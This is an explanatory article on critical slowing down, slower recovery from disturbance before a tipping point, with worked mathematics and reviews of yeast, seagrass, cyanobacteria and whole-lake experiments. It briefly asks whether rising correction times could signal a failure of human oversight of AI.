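# Critical slowing down: slower recovery as a warning of collapse, and whether it applies to human oversight of AI

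## Why recovery slows before a tipping point

Critical slowing down is the tendency of a system to recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point. A disturbance pushes the system away from its usual state, as a cold spring might do to a fish stock. A tipping point is a level of outside conditions, such as fishing pressure or temperature, beyond which the system moves to a different state. The term "critical slowing down" comes from physics, and ecologists were working with the idea by about 1980. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed work on slowing and other possible warning signs in ecosystems, the climate, epileptic seizures, asthma attacks and financial markets. Many such systems change little in appearance before they tip, and models of them are rarely good enough to locate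 the threshold, but the slowing should appear whatever the underlying mechanism.

Human oversight of AI means people checking what AI systems produce or do, and correcting what is wrong. If those people take longer and longer to find and correct errors, is oversight as a whole about to fail, as slow recovery can indicate for a fish stock? Slow recovery precedes some collapses and not others, for reasons that fairly simple mathematics can explain.

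### A ball in a valley

The standard picture is a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball's horizontal position represents the state of the system, such as the amount of grass on a pasture. The ball moves downhill slowly, with no momentum to carry it past the bottom of a valley. The bottom is a stable equilibrium, a state to which the system returns after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is all the ground from which the ball rolls back to it, and the crests on either side are the basin's edges. A crest is an unstable equilibrium, because a ball balanced exactly on it would stay there, but the slightest push would send it away for good.

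Outside conditions shape the landscape. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, use the example of a pasture under increasing grazing. Under light grazing there is one valley, at high biomass. As grazing increases, a second valley opens at low biomass, while the first becomes flatter and the crest between them moves towards the bottom of the first. When the crest reaches the bottom, the first valley disappears and the ball rolls all the way to the second, even if the last increase in grazing was tiny. Mathematicians call this kind of tipping point a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and both vanish.

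Going back is harder. The grass in the model obeys

dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − hV²/(V² + 1)

where V is the amount of grass, the first term is its growth, the second is what the animals eat, and h is the maximum grazing rate. Solving for the equilibria puts the fold at a grazing rate of about 2.60, where the grass collapses from 4.8 units to 0.44. A farmer who then eases grazing back to 2.5 gains almost nothing. The poor state lasts until the rate has dropped to about 1.79, and only there does the grass climb again, from 1.1 units to 7.7. This need to take conditions back well past the point of collapse is hysteresis. It is the main reason for wanting a warning before a fold.

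### A recovery rate that falls to zero

As the valley flattens its sides become gentler, and the ball takes longer to roll back. Scheffer and colleagues make this exact with about the smallest model that has both a valley bottom and a crest:

dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b)

Here x is the state of the system, c is a positive constant that sets the pace, and a is smaller than b. The two equilibria are x = a and x = b, where the state stops changing. Between them, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so dx/dt is negative and x falls back towards a. Below a, both brackets are negative, so their product is positive and x rises towards a. Therefore a is the stable equilibrium, the valley bottom, and b is the crest.

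Now disturb the system slightly, so that x = a + e, where e is small. Substituting gives

de/dt = −c(b − a)e + ce²

For a small disturbance the squared term is negligible, so e shrinks exponentially, in proportion to exp(−c(b − a)t). The recovery rate is therefore c(b − a), and the recovery time, in which a deviation shrinks to about 37% of its size, is 1/(c(b − a)). If c is 1 per day, a gap of 0.5 between the equilibria gives a recovery time of 2 days, and a gap of 0.05 gives 20 days. When the gap closes, the recovery rate is zero and small deviations no longer decay.

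What happens after the equilibria meet depends on how outside conditions move them. If a and b pass through each other, the stable one becomes unstable and the unstable one becomes stable. This is called a transcritical bifurcation, and Scheffer and colleagues describe their example this way. Setting a = −√μ, b = √μ and c = 1 in the same equation gives a fold instead, dx/dt = x² − μ, with a recovery rate of 2√μ. Once μ drops below zero, the right-hand side is positive everywhere, so no equilibrium is left and x grows without limit. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) uses this form of the fold to study sudden climate change.

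This slowing does not depend on the particular equation. In *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates*, van Nes and Scheffer (2007) credit Wissel with a general proof, published in 1984, and explain the reason in words. At the threshold, the equilibrium is changing from stable to unstable, so it neither attracts nor repels nearby states, and the recovery rate is zero. Before the threshold, the rate is positive. If the system changes continuously with conditions, the rate must pass through all the values in between as conditions approach the threshold.

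Because of the square root in 2√μ, the distance to the fold has to shrink a hundredfold for recovery to become ten times slower. Wissel (1981), in *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen?* ("Can ecological instabilities be predicted?"), suggested using this law to forecast tipping points. An observer would measure the recovery rate at several safe levels of the outside condition and plot its square against that condition. The points should lie on a straight line that reaches zero at the tipping point, so the observer can locate it without crossing it. He proposed a test on rotifers, tiny water animals that are easy to breed, with an experimenter removing a constant number every day. If the population grows logistically, its recovery rate is proportional to √(1 − E/E₁), where E is the daily harvest and E₁ is the largest harvest it can bear. At 75% of that maximum, the rotifers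 recover half as fast as an unharvested population, and the rate falls to a tenth only at 99%.

The pasture shows the same pattern. Its equation, linearised around the upper equilibrium, gives these values (in the model's own units of time):

| Grazing rate | Grass at equilibrium | Recovery rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
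| 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 26 |

Scheffer and colleagues write that slowing typically begins far from the threshold. It does here, since the recovery time has quadrupled by a grazing rate of 2.5, but most of the increase comes close to the threshold. Between 2.5 and 2.6, the grass thins by about 14%, which a farmer could blame on a dry month, while the recovery time rises fivefold. Recovery is therefore worth monitoring as well as the grass, though the signal is clearest when the threshold is already near.

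### What slow recovery does to a record of measurements

The direct way to measure the recovery rate is to push the system, gently enough that there is no risk of tipping it, and time its return. This test is impractical for a forest or an ocean current, but natural disturbances affect such systems all the time, and slow recovery changes the resulting fluctuations in two ways.

Let y be the deviation from equilibrium, and let a new random disturbance arrive after every interval Δt. Between arrivals the deviation shrinks by the factor α = exp(−Δt/T), where T is the recovery time. Each deviation is then what remains of the previous one plus something new:

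next y = α × (present y) + σε

where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the disturbances. The factor α is the lag-1 autocorrelation: how closely each measurement resembles the one before it, on a scale where 1 means that deviations do not fade. When T is long, α is close to 1. A system that has barely recovered from yesterday's disturbance looks today much as it did yesterday.

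The other mark is a larger variance, because old disturbances are still present when new ones arrive and they pile up. In the long run the variance must reproduce itself from one step to the next, so variance = α² × variance + σ², which rearranges to

variance = σ²/(1 − α²)

As α approaches 1 the denominator approaches zero and the variance grows without limit.

If a system is disturbed once a day and the disturbances have a constant variance σ², a recovery time of 2 days gives a day-to-day autocorrelation of exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and a variance of 1.58σ² in the system's state. With a recovery time of 20 days, the autocorrelation rises to exp(−0.05), or 0.95, and the variance to 10.5σ². Slowing recovery tenfold therefore raises the variance about 6.6-fold and the standard deviation about 2.6-fold, even though the disturbances are no larger.

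Scheffer and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation of a harvested population, using the pasture equation plus random disturbances. Far from the fold, the correlation between successive states was 0.76 and the population's standard deviation was 0.016. Closer to the fold, these rose to 0.90 and 0.091. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but their sizes do not match the simple formula, by which that rise in correlation should on its own increase the standard deviation by half. In the simulation it rose almost sixfold, and Scheffer and colleagues do not explain the difference. A smaller discrepancy is that the caption gives harvest rates of 1 and 2.6, whereas the plotted populations fit rates of about 1.8 and 2.5. The simulation is best read as an illustration of the direction of change.

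The formulas also show how the two signals can mislead. Variance depends on σ, so rougher weather raises it even if recovery has not slowed. Autocorrelation does not depend on σ, which makes it the better guide to recovery, but its formula holds only if each disturbance is independent of the last. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) points out that if disturbances become more alike from day to day, both signals can rise while the recovery rate stays the same. Random measurement error, by contrast, lowers the measured autocorrelation because it makes successive readings less alike.

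### Slow change, chance and speed

So far the landscape has changed slowly and the disturbances have been small, but a system can also leave its equilibrium in other ways. Ashwin and colleagues divide tipping into three types by cause: a gradual change of conditions that destroys the equilibrium, chance disturbances that push the system out of its basin, and a change of conditions too fast for the system to follow. They show all three in a single equation for the average temperature of an ocean-covered planet.

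Chance disturbances can carry the ball over the crest even if the valley keeps its shape, through either one large push or an unlucky run of small ones. Hastings and colleagues treat the single large push as a separate type and give the asteroid impact of 65 million years ago as the example. Recovery from small disturbances was no slower the day before the impact, so there was no slowing to detect.

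In practice, gradual change and random disturbances often combine to tip a system. In the two-equilibrium model, the crest is c(b − a)³/6 above the valley bottom, so halving the distance b − a between them cuts the height to an eighth. The average wait before random disturbances push the ball over the crest grows exponentially with that height, so it falls steeply as the two points move closer. A noisy system will therefore often tip well before it reaches the fold. Slower recovery may still show that such a system has become vulnerable, but it cannot be used to predict when the system will tip.

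When conditions change too fast, the valley keeps its shape but slides sideways, and the ball lags behind. If the valley slides fast enough, its crest overtakes the ball. Peat soil may behave like this. In one model, it has a stable state at every fixed air temperature, yet warming faster than a critical rate sets off a burst of heating and carbon release that researchers call the compost bomb. In the ocean-planet equation, when Ashwin and colleagues moved conditions from one setting to another at a rate of 0.18 per year, the temperature settled down again, but at 0.19 per year it ran away.

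Ashwin and colleagues concluded that tipping caused by chance or speed requires no change in the stability of the equilibrium, so there is no reason to assume that signals based on slowing will work for either. This is a little too strict for speed, as they partly acknowledge. Suppose the valley in dx/dt = x² − μ slides at a steady speed r. For an observer moving with it, the equation becomes the same fold with μ − r in place of μ. The lagging ball sits partway up the side, where the slope changes more gently, and recovers at the rate 2√(μ − r), so recovery slows if the sliding gradually speeds up.

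Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, tested what happens when the valley's speed rises and then falls, with random disturbances added. They kept the maximum speed just below the critical value, so the system could not tip without those disturbances. Autocorrelation and variance both rose, but when the valley was moving fastest, autocorrelation had only begun to increase and variance had hardly changed. Escape was most likely about 1.5 time units after the peak speed, so the signals did precede it. However, they would have been of little use for preventing it by slowing the change of conditions, because the fastest change was already over.

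Theory thus predicts the warning only for gradual change, and even then there are exceptions. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, collected models in which conditions change slowly and the system shifts abruptly, without slower recovery as a warning. In some of these models, though not all, the populations fluctuate chaotically and so never stay near an equilibrium to which they could return. In one of the chaotic models, a food chain of three species spread over six patches, slightly more randomness in the environment wipes out the top predator, and the variance of every population stays flat beforehand. In another, heavier predation drives a prey species to extinction, and its variance falls beforehand, whereas the expected warning is a rise.

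### Slowing without a collapse

The opposite error is also possible. Kéfi and colleagues used the pasture model to test whether the signals are specific to folds. They changed only its carrying capacity, the amount of grass the land could support without animals. At 10 units, the pasture has the fold described above. At 5.2, the grass declines steeply at one point but without a jump, and it recovers along the same path when grazing eases. At 2, it thins gradually, with no threshold. For each level of grazing, they simulated a series of 200 points and computed its autocorrelation and standard deviation.

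Both signals rose in all three pastures. In the steep but continuous case, the recovery rate fell almost to zero, as it does before a fold. In the smooth case, it fell part of the way and then increased again, and the signals rose less sharply. Kéfi and colleagues found the same rise before two other thresholds that involve no collapse to an alternative state: a transcritical bifurcation, where a population declines continuously to zero, and a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady population begins to cycle, as hares and lynx do.

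Slower recovery shows that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but not necessarily that it will change abruptly or that the change will be hard to reverse. Kéfi and colleagues add that the signals have no absolute scale. An autocorrelation of 0.9 means little without earlier values from the same system, and even a clear upward trend doesn't show how close the system is to a tipping point.

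They do not see this as a reason to abandon the signals. A manager may want to know that a system is losing stability even if no catastrophe follows. Whether to act on an alarm then depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly compared with doing nothing. That is reasonable, though it changes what the signal is for. Claiming that a collapse is coming requires different evidence: abrupt shifts in the system's past, records that cluster around two distinct states, or a known mechanism that could hold the system in either state.

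### Three questions for any case

These difficulties differ in kind, so a study can overcome one and still fail on another. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), a study of honeybee colonies, separates them into three questions that apply equally well to other systems.

Recovery slows before a tipping point only if the system has an equilibrium that loses its stability as conditions change, and if conditions change slowly compared with the recovery itself. A rising warning signal is not enough to show that a system meets these requirements, since the signal can also rise where no tipping point exists. Proverbio and colleagues observe that researchers without a good model often assume that a shift is coming and then read the trends as warnings of it, which is circular.

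Detecting the slowing requires a measurement interval suited to the recovery time. In the example with daily disturbances, recovery slowed from 2 days to 20, and the autocorrelation of daily readings rose from 0.61 to 0.95. The autocorrelation of monthly readings would rise from practically zero to about 0.22, which is easy to miss in a short record. The choice of what to measure also matters, because in a system with many parts, only some of them recover slowly near the threshold. Hastings and colleagues also describe chains in which one system causes another to tip, but the first system's own fluctuations give no warning.

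Slower recovery is a useful warning of collapse only if it appears early enough for someone to act, is rarer in systems that survive, and adds something to what a plain look at the system would reveal. Before a fold, it may well add something. In the pasture, recovery time rose fivefold while the grass thinned by 14%. But if the animals eat a fixed share of the grass, which is how Kéfi and colleagues produced their transcritical case, the amount of grass falls in exact proportion to the recovery rate, so weighing the grass gives the same warning with far less effort.

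## Yeast cultures and seagrass beds

The most direct test of critical slowing down is to put a population under a chosen amount of stress, disturb it and time its recovery. Researchers have done this with microbes in the laboratory and, with more difficulty, with seagrass on a mudflat.

### How sharing food creates a fold

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew budding yeast on sucrose (table sugar). Yeast cells break sucrose down outside the cell, so each one feeds partly on sugar its neighbours have digested. Cells therefore get too little food when the population is sparse, and they run out of sugar when it is crowded. Growth per cell was about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones.

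The researchers stressed the yeast by diluting it every day, moving a small part of each culture into fresh medium and discarding the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, one cell in 750 is transferred, so the population must grow 750-fold by the next day, about nine and a half doublings, to maintain its size.

A simplified version of the yeast's day shows where the fold comes from. Let s be the density just after the move, G(s) the factor by which a population of that density multiplies in a day, and D the dilution factor. Then

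next s = s × G(s)/D

and the population is in equilibrium where G(s) = D. Because the cells share food, a graph of G against s has a hump, and a horizontal line at height D can cut it twice. At the left-hand cut, a population that is slightly too small fails to keep up and shrinks further, so this is the crest of the landscape. The right-hand cut is the valley bottom. More dilution raises the line, and the two cuts move together until they meet at the top of the hump. Above that, no population can keep up.

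The same picture explains the slowing. Each day, a small deviation from the right-hand equilibrium changes by a factor of 1 + sG′(s)/D, where G′ is the slope of the hump. On the falling side the slope is negative, so the deviation shrinks, provided the slope is not too steep. At the top the slope is zero and the factor is 1, so the deviation stays the same size.

Dai and colleagues located both equilibria experimentally by starting cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, every population survived. Between 500 and 1,600, large populations survived and small ones died out. Of the identical cultures that began near the critical density, some survived and others died out. At higher factors, every population collapsed.

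### What the yeast did near the threshold

After mapping the threshold, the team let populations settle at each dilution factor and followed at least 46 replicate populations for five days. The typical time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week, mostly at dilution factors above 1,200. The return time, estimated separately by fitting an exponential curve to populations as they settled, also rose. The standard deviation of the density more than doubled. The variance formula for a system with steady random disturbances predicts at least a 1.6-fold increase in standard deviation from the change in correlation time alone, so the two measurements agree reasonably well.

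Dai and colleagues compared their warning signals with one another rather than with the cell count, so their comparison doesn't show whether any signal was better than counting cells. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, more than quadrupled. If the standard deviation only roughly doubled, the mean must have fallen by about half, and that fall would have been a warning too. One of the signals, the asymmetry of the fluctuations, showed no consistent change.

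The researchers also subjected some populations to a much larger shock, a day in medium with 30 grams of salt per litre. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, and those at higher ones died out. The highest factor in this test was 825, about half of what the yeast could survive without the salt, and fluctuations only began to grow substantially at around 1,000. A one-day shock could therefore kill a population whose fluctuations still looked normal. Slowing reflects how a population responds to small disturbances near its equilibrium, while surviving a large shock depends on how far that equilibrium is from the threshold for collapse.

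### Forecasting the collapse point

Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018), in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, used the same kind of yeast culture to try a method related to Wissel's extrapolation from safe levels of stress. At dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300, they started populations at random densities below the equilibrium and measured them daily as they recovered. They ran six to ten parallel experiments at each dilution factor, with seven identical wells per experiment.

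The daily measurements give a growth rate at each density the population passes through. At any one density, growth is slower at a dilution factor of 1,300 than at 1,200, and a straight line through the two rates reaches zero at some higher factor. At that factor, a population of that density would be in equilibrium, neither growing nor shrinking. Repeating this for each density traces the equilibria at dilution factors the population has not yet experienced.

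This partly answers the objection that recovery also slows before thresholds that involve no collapse. The traced curve shows what kind of threshold lies ahead, and for the yeast it bent back on itself, as it does at a fold. The curve also shows how large a disturbance would be fatal. At a dilution factor of 1,400, the forecast put the stable density at 57,500 cells per microlitre and the critical density at 24,800, so a population that lost more than about 57% of its cells would die out.

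The forecast placed the fold at 1,582. In the team's own cultures, yeast survived at 1,400 and died out at 1,600, so the forecast is within the right range but close to the upper end. A growth model fitted to the measurements put the fold at about 1,505, which makes the forecast 5% too high. The error is larger for the distance left before the fold, which is what a manager needs to know. From 1,300, that distance is 282 by the forecast and 205 by the model, so the forecast overestimates it by more than a third, and an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. Ghadami and colleagues stress that the model is itself uncertain. A second forecast, from dying populations at 1,600, 1,700 and 1,800, gave 1,547.

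Both forecasts started fairly near the fold, because the method only works when the slowing is large enough to measure. It also needs bigger pushes than the usual warning signals do, because it can only chart densities that the disturbed population passes through. The future crest lies inside today's basin, so in principle a push can reach it safely, but someone who does not know where today's crest is may push the population past it.

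### Clearing seagrass in Mauritania

The Banc d'Arguin, an area of tidal flats off the Mauritanian coast, is the southern limit of the seagrass *Zostera noltii*. The main stress there is drying out. Plants higher on the shore spend longer out of the water, and recent large die-offs have occurred mostly among them. For *Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* (2018), El-Hacen, Bouma and colleagues chose a low site and a high site in one continuous meadow. At each they killed all the seagrass in 27 plots of one square metre and three of nine square metres by covering it with plastic tarpaulins for two weeks. They left three other plots alone for comparison, and estimated seagrass cover roughly monthly for two years.

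Their measure of recovery was the speed at which the edge of a bare patch moved inwards. During the growing season, which in this hot place is winter and spring, the averages were:

| | Small plots (mm per day) | Large plots (mm per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Low zone | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| High zone | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Low zone divided by high zone | 5.1 | 7.7 |

The published result, that recovery was 6.38 times slower in the high zone, matches the mean of the two ratios. The fivefold difference is the safer figure because the paper gives a standard error of 0.1 for large plots in the high zone, which is three times the estimate, though it may be a misprint. Recovery was still clearly slower in the high zone. After two years, the low plots had almost completely regrown and none of the high plots had. A large clearing in the high zone had still not fully regrown after three and a half years.

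The experiment is not enough to support El-Hacen and colleagues' conclusion that these meadows are on the verge of tipping points, especially higher on the shore. It compares two places under different stress and does not follow one bed to collapse, and two levels of stress cannot show whether the recovery rate is approaching zero. Seagrass that dries out for longer each day may simply grow more slowly without being near a threshold.

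The sites differed in more than height. The low zone had more than twice as much organic matter in its sediment, and sudden deposits of sediment twice set back the regrowth, especially in the high zone. Using three groups of plots at each site helps average out differences between plots, but with only one high site and one low site, any other difference between the sites could be mistaken for an effect of height. Recovery also varied with patch size. Within the low zone, large plots recovered less than half as fast as small ones because all the regrowth came from plants creeping in from the edges.

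The film that microbes form on bare mud gives some independent reason to suspect a tipping point. Plots with denser films regrew more slowly, and such a film may make the mud airless and toxic to seagrass, which could keep a bare patch bare. In the experiment, however, every cleared plot at least began to recover. In *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2017) also found slower regrowth under stress, though in the marshes the stress was more flooding rather than less.

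### Following cyanobacteria to collapse

In one laboratory experiment, researchers did follow populations of cyanobacteria all the way to collapse. These photosynthetic bacteria need light, but too much damages them. A dense culture survives bright light by shading itself. Once the light is strong enough to thin the culture, more light gets through and thins it further, which produces a fold.

Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, kept two such cultures in 1.7-litre vessels and raised the light every day until both collapsed. Every four or five days they flushed each vessel with fresh medium equal to a tenth of its volume, which removed 3–5% of the cells, and timed the recovery. In both vessels recovery began to slow well before the collapse, and it tended to slow faster as the collapse approached. The trend remained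 statistically significant when the sixth and last flush was excluded. Autocorrelation in the small natural fluctuations also rose, though with a lot of scatter, and variance showed no significant trend.

The density of the cultures stayed fairly high until the end, so here measuring recovery added information that density alone did not provide. How efficiently the cells used light was at least as good a warning sign. This efficiency fell in a straight line as the light increased, and was near zero at the collapse. Anyone who knew that light damage was the danger could have tracked it from small samples without disturbing the culture. Recovery time is more useful when nobody knows the mechanism.

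Veraart and colleagues accept that chance shocks make it impossible to predict when a system will tip, and suggest using slowing to rank systems from resilient to fragile. Faassen, Veraart and colleagues (2015) later studied light-stressed cyanobacteria in *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*. They found the delayed recovery that a fold should produce when conditions improve, but the cells also adapted to bright light and avoided the predicted extinction, which suggests that a threshold can move while someone is measuring how close a system is to it.

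### Why the laboratory results are so clear

Researchers found the threshold in the yeast experiments by crossing it, though its exact position is a little uncertain. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, a re-analysis of the data from Dai and colleagues, puts it at 1,600, while Ghadami and colleagues estimated 1,505 for their own cultures. These estimates are close enough to establish that the signals rose as the yeast approached a real collapse, which nobody can yet say of the seagrass.

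Following 46 replicate populations for five days gives 184 pairs of successive days from which to calculate the autocorrelation. Getting as many pairs from a single population would take about half a year of unchanging conditions. Forests and economies cannot be replicated in this way.

The researchers also knew the size and timing of each disturbance, so they did not have to guess whether a slow recovery was due to a weaker system or a bigger disturbance. (The nearest equivalent for human oversight is to plant known errors in the work that people check.) But repeated disturbances can themselves do harm. *Phytoplankton responses to repeated pulse perturbations* describes a tank experiment in which added nutrients did not significantly slow recovery, but the series of disturbances significantly affected it. After the third disturbance, some tanks failed to recover before the experiment ended.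 This is a weak point in the cyanobacteria study, because each successive flush came under brighter light in both vessels, and there was no culture under constant light to separate the effect of light from that of repeated flushing.

Finally, the stress has to change slowly. In the yeast tests it was constant while the researchers took their measurements. In *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, van der Bolt and van Nes (2021) modeled a sparse population of cyanobacteria in dim light that then brightens eightfold. If the light rises slowly, the population grows and shades itself. If it rises by more than about 50 units a day, completing the change in two weeks, growth cannot keep up and the population collapses, although a healthy equilibrium exists at every light level along the way. Just below that speed, random fluctuations in the light can still cause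 a collapse, and slow fluctuations are more dangerous than rapid ones of the same size. Veraart and colleagues had raised their light by 23 units a day in one vessel and 29 in the other, about half the model's critical speed, though their cultures started from different conditions. As of 2021, nobody had observed a collapse of this kind in a real ecosystem.

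## Lakes pushed towards a change of state

Researchers can alter the entire food web of a small lake. Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, were once the two basins of a single hourglass-shaped lake. An earth dike now separates them, so ecologists can change one and leave the other unchanged for comparison. Peter covers 2.7 hectares and Paul 1.7, and both have the same weather.

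### Adding bass to Peter Lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an attempt to turn Peter Lake's food web into one like Paul Lake's. In early 2008 Peter had about 39 adult largemouth bass, whereas Paul had a few hundred. Peter's dominant fish were small species that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. More bass should mean fewer small fish, larger zooplankton and heavier grazing on the algae, a chain of effects ecologists call a trophic cascade.

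The team first added 1,200 golden shiners to strengthen the small fish's dominance, and then 42 bass: 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 in July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,300 young bass. The survivors grew large enough to eat fish the following year. By mid-August 2010, Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake in its number of small fish, mass of zooplankton and level of chlorophyll, the green pigment ecologists use to measure algae.

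For three summers the researchers trapped small fish, netted zooplankton and measured chlorophyll every day in both lakes. Floating sensors also measured chlorophyll every five minutes. The researchers calculated most of the signals from the previous 28 days of daily chlorophyll readings. To estimate the recovery rate, they fitted a line predicting each day's reading from the previous day's and subtracted its slope from 1.

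Peter Lake's autocorrelation was close to 1 from about the end of June to early August 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. Its recovery rate was near zero at about the same times. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times much higher than in Paul Lake. Slow fluctuations had begun to outweigh fast ones by late 2008. The rise in autocorrelation gave more than thirteen months' warning before the food web had finished changing.

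Carpenter and colleagues write that the warning signals were discernible when the transition was already underway, and that they do not know its exact mechanism. Trap catches of small fish were also falling, and the team did not test whether the statistics gave an earlier warning than the catches.

Swings in chlorophyll may also have caused the high autocorrelation. Chlorophyll in Peter varied widely in 2009 and early 2010, as the team had expected from cycles of grazers and algae. A smooth 20-day cycle produces a day-to-day autocorrelation of about 0.95 even if recovery has not slowed, and the published methods don't mention removing such cycles before calculating it. A separate statistical test found nonlinear behaviour in Peter but not in Paul, which supports the view that Peter's food web was reorganising, but the test doesn't measure recovery.

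### Stopping a bloom

The team's later experiments dealt with a problem that lake managers face. Fertiliser and sewage can cause blooms of cyanobacteria, which may poison wildlife, livestock and people. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) describes fertilising Peter Lake and a third lake, Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown. Each received nitrogen and 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, which for the whole of Peter Lake is only about 80 grams of phosphorus a day. Paul Lake again received no fertiliser.

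They calculated the standard deviation and autocorrelation over 28-day windows and looked for a rise of more than two standard deviations above the reference lake. Their method, quickest detection, accumulates evidence over time instead of judging each reading alone. One common form keeps a running score R:

new R = (1 + old R) × L

where L is how many times likelier today's reading is if the lake has changed than if it has not. The alarm sounds when R passes a preset level. If readings follow a normal distribution and the change being sought is a rise of two standard deviations, an unremarkable reading gives L = 0.14 and a reading two standard deviations high gives L = 7.4. Three such high readings in a row lift the score from 0 to about 465. However, successive 28-day windows share 27 of their days, so three high readings are far from three independent pieces of evidence, and the preset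 level has to allow for that.

Peter Lake bloomed after 70 days of fertilising. Both signals, autocorrelation and standard deviation, had risen more than 55 days earlier, within about two weeks of the first dose. In Tuesday Lake the autocorrelation also rose after about two weeks, but the standard deviation did not rise until day 80, and no cyanobacterial bloom followed. Carpenter and colleagues interpret the two signals together, so they count Tuesday Lake as a correct forecast of no bloom. Autocorrelation alone would have given a false alarm. Because it rose at a similar time in both lakes, it may have been responding to the fertiliser rather than to an approaching bloom.

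In 2015, a team led by Michael Pace tried acting on the warning signals. The experiment, published as *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017), had two reference lakes, one with no added nutrients and one that received them continuously. The researchers began fertilising Peter Lake on 1 June, at the same daily dose as before, and planned to stop once the signals crossed boundaries set in advance. They stopped after four weeks, on day 180 of the year (29 June), according to *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019).

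Algal growth in Peter soon declined, and the lake returned to conditions similar to those in the unfertilised lake. A large bloom formed in the lake still receiving nutrients. Pace said the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom (Samarrai, 2017, *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*). Carpenter told Wisconsin Public Radio that the method gave two to about six weeks' notice, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts.

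This is a rare case of researchers acting on a warning signal in a whole ecosystem, and the warning came early enough for the remedy to work. The continuously fertilised lake was not an exact match for Peter Lake, but Peter had bloomed at the same dose before, so it was reasonable to expect another bloom. It is less clear how much the signals contributed, because cutting off the nutrients would probably have reduced the algae whatever prompted the decision. A fairer test of the signals would compare Peter with a matching lake where researchers stopped fertilising once chlorophyll itself passed a chosen level.

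The remedy was also unusually easy because the researchers controlled the nutrient supply. Pace limited the claim to lakes where managers can quickly reduce nutrients or treat the algae, and added that reducing nutrients from the start would be better.

*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) examines the signals across six whole-lake fertilisations, five of which produced blooms. At least one signal preceded the peak in all but one case. This is a lenient standard, because the researchers tracked several variables and more than one statistic for each, and because a bloom is visible well before its peak.

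A later fertilisation gave more mixed results. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics of algal blooms* reports that the standard deviation of most variables rose before the bloom, but autocorrelation and differences between places within the lake gave little or no warning, although *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) had found such spatial signals before another induced bloom. The weak autocorrelation signal matters because the standard deviation can rise simply from an increase in algae. If fluctuations are a constant share of the total, doubling the algae doubles the standard deviation.

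### Whether a bloom is a tipping point

Theory gives good reason to expect folds in some lakes. Batt and colleagues use a model in which phosphorus settles into the sediment and returns to the water much faster once the water is rich in it. The clear state vanishes when the yearly phosphorus input reaches about 1.00 gram per square metre. Solving their equations shows that phosphorus in the water then quadruples, from about 1.35 to 5.4 grams per square metre. The clear state returns only when the input falls below about 0.52, roughly half the level at which it was lost.

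That process takes years and is different from a summer bloom. Batt and colleagues say that the 2015 experiment resembles models with a Hopf bifurcation. In these models recovery also slows, but algae and grazers then begin to cycle, and there is no second stable state where the lake could get stuck.

Peter Lake's longer history gives no clear evidence of a threshold of any kind. Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, in *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, reviewed 33 years during which researchers fertilised the lake nine times. In seven of the nine, average chlorophyll over the season rose in proportion to the nutrients added. A seasonal average could hide a sudden jump within the summer, but one would expect a proportional response from a lake without a tipping point. The reversal in 2015 does not settle the matter, because a lake stopped short of a fold would recover, and so would a lake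 with no fold.

### Lakes without an experiment

Data on most lakes come from samples taken every few weeks, not from experiments. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) chose five well-studied lakes with known abrupt shifts. They took 16 series of measurements leading up to a shift, such as water clarity or the abundance of one kind of plankton, and tested four signals on each: autocorrelation, standard deviation, asymmetry, and the weight of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones.

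The signals moved in the expected direction in 36 of the 64 tests and failed in the other 28, or 44%. At least one signal worked in 14 of the 16 series, often years in advance, but chance could produce the same result. Autocorrelation and the weight of slow fluctuations rose in the same ten series, so the four signals amount to about three separate ones. If three independent signals each had a 50% chance of moving in the expected direction, at least one would do so in 14 of 16 series on average.

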